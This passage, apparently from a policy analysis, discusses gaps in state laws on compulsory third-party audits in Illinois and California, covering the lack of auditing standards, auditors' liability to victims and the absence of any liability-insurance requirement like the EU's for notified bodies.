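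The lack of standards is more urgent because Illinois's compulsory audits start in January 2028, a year before California has to open its register. The first auditors will have to decide for themselves what counts as best practice, and if an incident follows, a court may have little to compare their work with except other auditors' work.

Victims can sue negligent auditors in all three states, and two of the states can also revoke their registration or approval. But none of the laws requires auditors to carry liability insurance, as the EU generally requires of notified bodies, so victims who won a lawsuit might be unable to collect damages. California could make insurance a condition of registration, provided that auditors could buy it.
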